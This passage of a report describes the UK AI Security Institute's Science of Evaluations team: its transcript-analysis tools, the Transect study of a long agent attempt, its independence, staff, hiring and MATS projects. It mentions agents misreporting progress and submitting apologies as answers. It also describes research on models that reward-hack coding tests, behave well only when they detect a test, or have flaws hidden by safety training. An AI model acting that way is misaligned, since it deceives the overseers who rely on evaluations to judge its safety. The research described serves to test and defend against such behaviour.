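The scanner runs in Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with Meridian Labs on top of Inspect. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the program can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and comes with ready-made scanners, including one for attempts to use unavailable tools. It also accepts transcripts from other companies' software, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it advised on some of the program's features. Testing teams can use a tool like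 this to find many faults themselves, without waiting for a specialist to review their results.

Scanners are less helpful when an evaluator needs to follow a very long attempt. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a package that uses Scout to set out a whole attempt on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used or the times when a human operator stepped in. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the relevant part of the transcript so a reader can check it.

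The researchers tried Transect on a single attempt to write a machine learning paper from a research brief. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, generated almost 13 million tokens and delegated work to other agents 79 times. It spent a long time at the start setting up permissions and tools, with frequent help from the operator. Roughly three quarters of the tokens went on drafting the paper and reviewing the drafts. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising".

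Marking only the finished paper would not have shown any of this. Pilditch and colleagues could not tell from one attempt whether the agent was short of ideas or the set-up steered it towards other work. The timeline does suggest experiments that could show which, such as granting the permissions in advance or making the agent compare several ideas before it starts writing.

The labels are less certain than they look in the timeline. Opus 4.7 did both the original work and the labelling. It labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. The researchers note that this measures consistency, and that only a comparison with human labels could show whether the labels were right. A separate scanner, used to identify why agents had opened one another's files, left 558 of 922 cases unclear. Simpler checks may be more useful for now. For example, the researchers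 looked up the agent's 46 references in three public databases and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of the 69 references in a human-written paper on the same problem.

### Can an internal team be independent?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in the agenda that the team aims to be "an independent voice" on the quality of measurements by AISI and other organisations. This claim is easier to accept for other organisations' measurements than for those of AISI, since the team is part of it. However, AISI relies on AI developers for access to unreleased models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them.

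The team is part of AISI, so when it reviews the institute's work, it is judging colleagues. It does not publish these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often it objects or whether reports change as a result. The team can also end up partly reviewing its own advice, for example if it recommends a token budget to the cyber group and later reviews the results. Financial auditors face the same conflict, which is why many countries restrict the consulting they can do for companies they audit.

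On the other hand, an outsider could not have found the fault in B4's results. The tasks were private, and from the pass rate alone, the model would have looked weak. Only someone with access to the transcripts could discover that it was submitting apologies as answers. An insider can also correct a draft before it reaches a developer or a minister, while an outside critic usually has to wait for publication.

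The team has also criticised AISI's methods in public. Its study of test-time compute implied that AISI's earlier cyber estimates were too low. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI said it now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how their results change. It is also trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result.

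This is good evidence that the team's research can change AISI's practice, but weaker evidence that the team is independent. AISI had already warned that its token limit might hide some abilities, and in March 2026 it had published results that suggested the same. The compute study and the transcript study also both found that tests could make models look less capable than they were. An institute that exists to warn about dangerous capabilities loses little by admitting this. It would be more awkward to admit that it had exaggerated a danger, and the team is not known to have published such a finding about AISI's reports.

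AISI could make the claim of independence easier to test by routinely publishing quality checks alongside its scores, as its own case study advises. This would not require revealing sensitive tasks. The case study gave refusal rates for a private set of cyber tests without identifying the tasks or the models.

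## Who works on the team, and how has it hired?

Cozmin Ududec, who leads the team, used to help run the tests that the team now checks. Ududec also mentors at MATS, a fellowship programme for people starting out in AI safety research, and the biography on its website is the fullest public account of Ududec's career. Ududec has a physics doctorate from the University of Waterloo and the Perimeter Institute, on how to derive quantum theory from simple first principles. Before joining AISI, Ududec was chief scientist at a Cambridge startup, leading 25 researchers who worked on making electricity grids more efficient and less polluting.

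According to a MATS biography, Ududec joined AISI "early in its life" and held several roles, including co-leading the team responsible for pre-deployment testing. The biography gives no dates, but Ududec was speaking for AISI at a conference by July 2024.

AISI has not explained the appointment, so its significance can only be inferred. Someone who has run tests on unreleased models probably knows where such tests tend to go wrong. Testers may also take criticism better from a former colleague. But Ududec may end up judging methods he or she helped choose, which adds to doubts about whether an internal team can be independent.

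One publication suggests that the past role has not prevented criticism of the testing programme. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), AISI's full study of 6,390 transcripts, appears under Ududec's name on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It describes pass rates as the main statistic in AISI's pre-deployment reports and sets out the limits of this measure. For example, two models with the same pass rate may differ in how often they misreport their progress. The paper does not criticise any particular report.

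### Who publishes under the team's name

AISI does not publish a staff list for the team, so its research papers are the best guide to who works there. Ududec wrote the HiBayES paper with Lennart Luettgau, Harry Coppock, Magda Dubois and Christopher Summerfield. Dubois also led the autograder paper, written with Coppock, and the seven-step guide to reading transcripts, written with Ekin Zorer. The other recurring names are Toby Pilditch, who worked on optstop and Transect, and McFadyen and Jorgensen, who worked on test-time compute.

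Many of these people probably belong to the team, but authorship doesn't prove it. Summerfield was a research director for the whole institute by June 2026, according to AISI's *About* page. The seven-step guide had co-authors from several other organisations. The *AISI Blog* (2026) also lists a March study of cyber tests under Science of Evaluations, although AISI ran it with an outside company, Irregular.

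AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists Ududec, Luettgau, Coppock, Dubois and Zorer among its contributors, but it gives only names, so it doesn't show who is on the team. Some members may not appear in any list of authors, particularly if they spend their time on confidential reviews of test reports.

AISI has not published a headcount or budget for Science of Evaluations, or said how many people have left. The institute as a whole had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding in June 2026.

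### The research directors

In early 2025, AISI advertised for researchers to join the team, promising coaching from their manager and mentorship from its research directors, "including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal". By November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page listed Irving as a former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director.

Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) recalled that about 80% of the advisory work at first went to technical research on safety cases, and the other 20% to everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. Those proportions gradually reversed, and by the end Irving was spending about 80% of the time across most of AISI's research teams. The Science of Evaluations team could therefore consult a senior adviser who knew its subject, but it shared that adviser with many other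 teams.

Irving announced the move in May 2026, citing family reasons for returning to California, and planned to keep advising AISI. Reed (2026), who interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June, describes Irving as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution drew its first researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, another research group. Its announcement does not mention the Science of Evaluations team as a source of staff.

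Gal's connection with the institute went back further, to 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce made Gal its first research director. Christ Church, Gal's Oxford college, reported the appointment in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, and in about August 2025 it still described Gal as AISI's research director. The institute's leadership list of June 2026 names Summerfield as research director and omits Gal, who had probably stepped down by then. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page lists Gal as an associate professor and head of a machine learning research group.

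The research directors probably did not manage the team directly. The person hired through AISI's 2026 advert *Workstream Lead* would report to the deputy director of the Research Unit. Nate Burnikell, a former deputy director of the unit, set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. If Ududec also reports to the deputy director, the team lost two advisers when Irving and Gal left, but its line of management did not change.

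### Two adverts in 2025

The adverts of early 2025 and August 2025 show how quickly the team took shape. In the first, AISI mostly described what the team "will" do, and it offered applicants a say in the team's vision and strategy "as an early hire". The work had two parts, measuring the abilities of existing models and predicting those of new ones.

Ideally, AISI wanted to predict a model's performance early in its training, from its architecture, its data or the amount of computation used to train it. These predictions would give AISI advance warning when a model was likely to become capable enough to need extra safety measures. AISI was especially interested in predicting performance on long, complex agent tasks, which it expected to become the most important kind of evaluation.

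By August, AISI was recruiting for a team that already reviewed reports, advised testers and ran its own research projects. It welcomed experience from other fields, including psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits.

Psychometrics is a good fit because exam boards and AI testers face a similar problem. A candidate's score depends on both the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The Rasch model, one of the simplest in psychometrics, puts the two on a common scale:

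chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to about 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to about 88% if ability is two units higher. With AI models in place of the candidates and tasks in place of the questions, this is a simple version of what the team is trying to build. According to MATS, Ududec's main interests include statistical models that connect performance with the characteristics of AI models and tasks.

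A psychometrician would recognise much of the mathematics, but the comparison with exams has limits. An exam board can use thousands of candidates to work out how difficult its questions are, while AISI may have only a dozen comparable models. Some of those models may share training data or come from the same developer, so they may not be independent.

Both adverts survive only as copies on job boards. The JobLeads copy includes the passage on predictive evaluations, which other copies of the same advert leave out, so a missing topic may not reflect a change in the team's priorities.

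No 2026 job advert for the team is known. AISI did recruit for other teams that year, through adverts titled *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for Model Transparency, and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. It also advertised for research scientists without naming a team, and some of those recruits could have joined Science of Evaluations. In November 2026, AISI had no technical vacancies.

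### Pay and selection

In August 2025, AISI offered recruits to the team between £65,000 and £75,000 at the lowest level and up to £145,000 at the highest. It offered £85,000 to £135,000 in its general advert of April 2026, *Research Scientist, AISI*.

Each total is a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which AISI pays to technical staff. AISI says the allowance is part of normal pay and that staff can spend it as they like. The arrangement presumably helps the institute compete for people who could earn more at an AI company.

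The split between base salary and allowance affects pensions, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary only. For a researcher earning £70,000, half as base salary and half as allowance, AISI would contribute about £10,140 a year. If the whole £70,000 were base salary, it would contribute about £20,280.

The selection process described in early 2025 included technical tests, meetings with technical and non-technical staff, a conversation with the workstream lead and a final one with senior managers. AISI's general process for technical jobs was much the same in late 2026. Applicants sent a CV and a short statement, took one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and had two to four interviews.

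AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Security vetting may be a greater obstacle for applicants from abroad. Not every job requires it. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten or more.

### Working with outsiders

The team can also get help without hiring anyone. In late 2024, AISI invited academics to apply as collaborators by sending a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal. They could do hands-on research with AISI staff or just give advice. AISI expected most projects to last four to six months, and sometimes offered funding or computing power. The results would be public.

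AISI's examples of existing collaborations were about "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a trained model) and reducing deception by AI models. None was clearly about the science of evaluations. AISI has not said how many academics joined the team's projects through the call.

MATS is another route. Its fellows work on a project with a mentor, and Ududec offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week in London. The projects on offer changed noticeably during 2026.

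The earlier list, MATS's *Coz Ududec*, dates from around the programme's Winter 2026 cohort and closely matches the team's published research. It includes statistical models of performance, forecasts of when models will cross a danger threshold, and tools for analysing transcripts. One project would use hints to measure partial progress. For example, if two models fail a task, but one then succeeds with one hint and the other needs five, the first is probably closer to solving it alone. Another project would measure how far agents have goals and pursue them coherently.

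The later list, MATS's *Cozmin Ududec*, focuses on how training shapes behaviour. Its main question is why training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour much more widely. For example, if developers accidentally reward a model for cheating on coding tests, it might become generally dishonest, learn to cheat whenever software marks its work, or cheat only on tests like those used in training. All three versions could get the same score on the original tests.

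Fellows would study this in "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. They would compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. They could also keep a task the same but change the clues about whether the model is helping a user or taking a test. A third project would follow a model through later safety training to see whether the training removes the flaw or merely hides it.

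This is further from statistics, but it matters for whether evaluations are reliable. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every evaluation and still cause harm in ordinary use. If safety training has hidden a behaviour, testers may find it only by recreating conditions like those in which the model learned it.

The new projects also require different skills. MATS asks for people who can modify and debug code for fine-tuning language models, and can design experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. A background in statistics is still useful, but a psychometrician with little programming experience would struggle to qualify.

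It is unclear whether the whole team is moving in this direction. MATS presents the subject as "one current research interest", and the biography on the same page still lists forecasting and statistical models. The team's work in October 2026, on Transect, was about reading transcripts. AISI has not said whether any of Ududec's fellows later joined the team.
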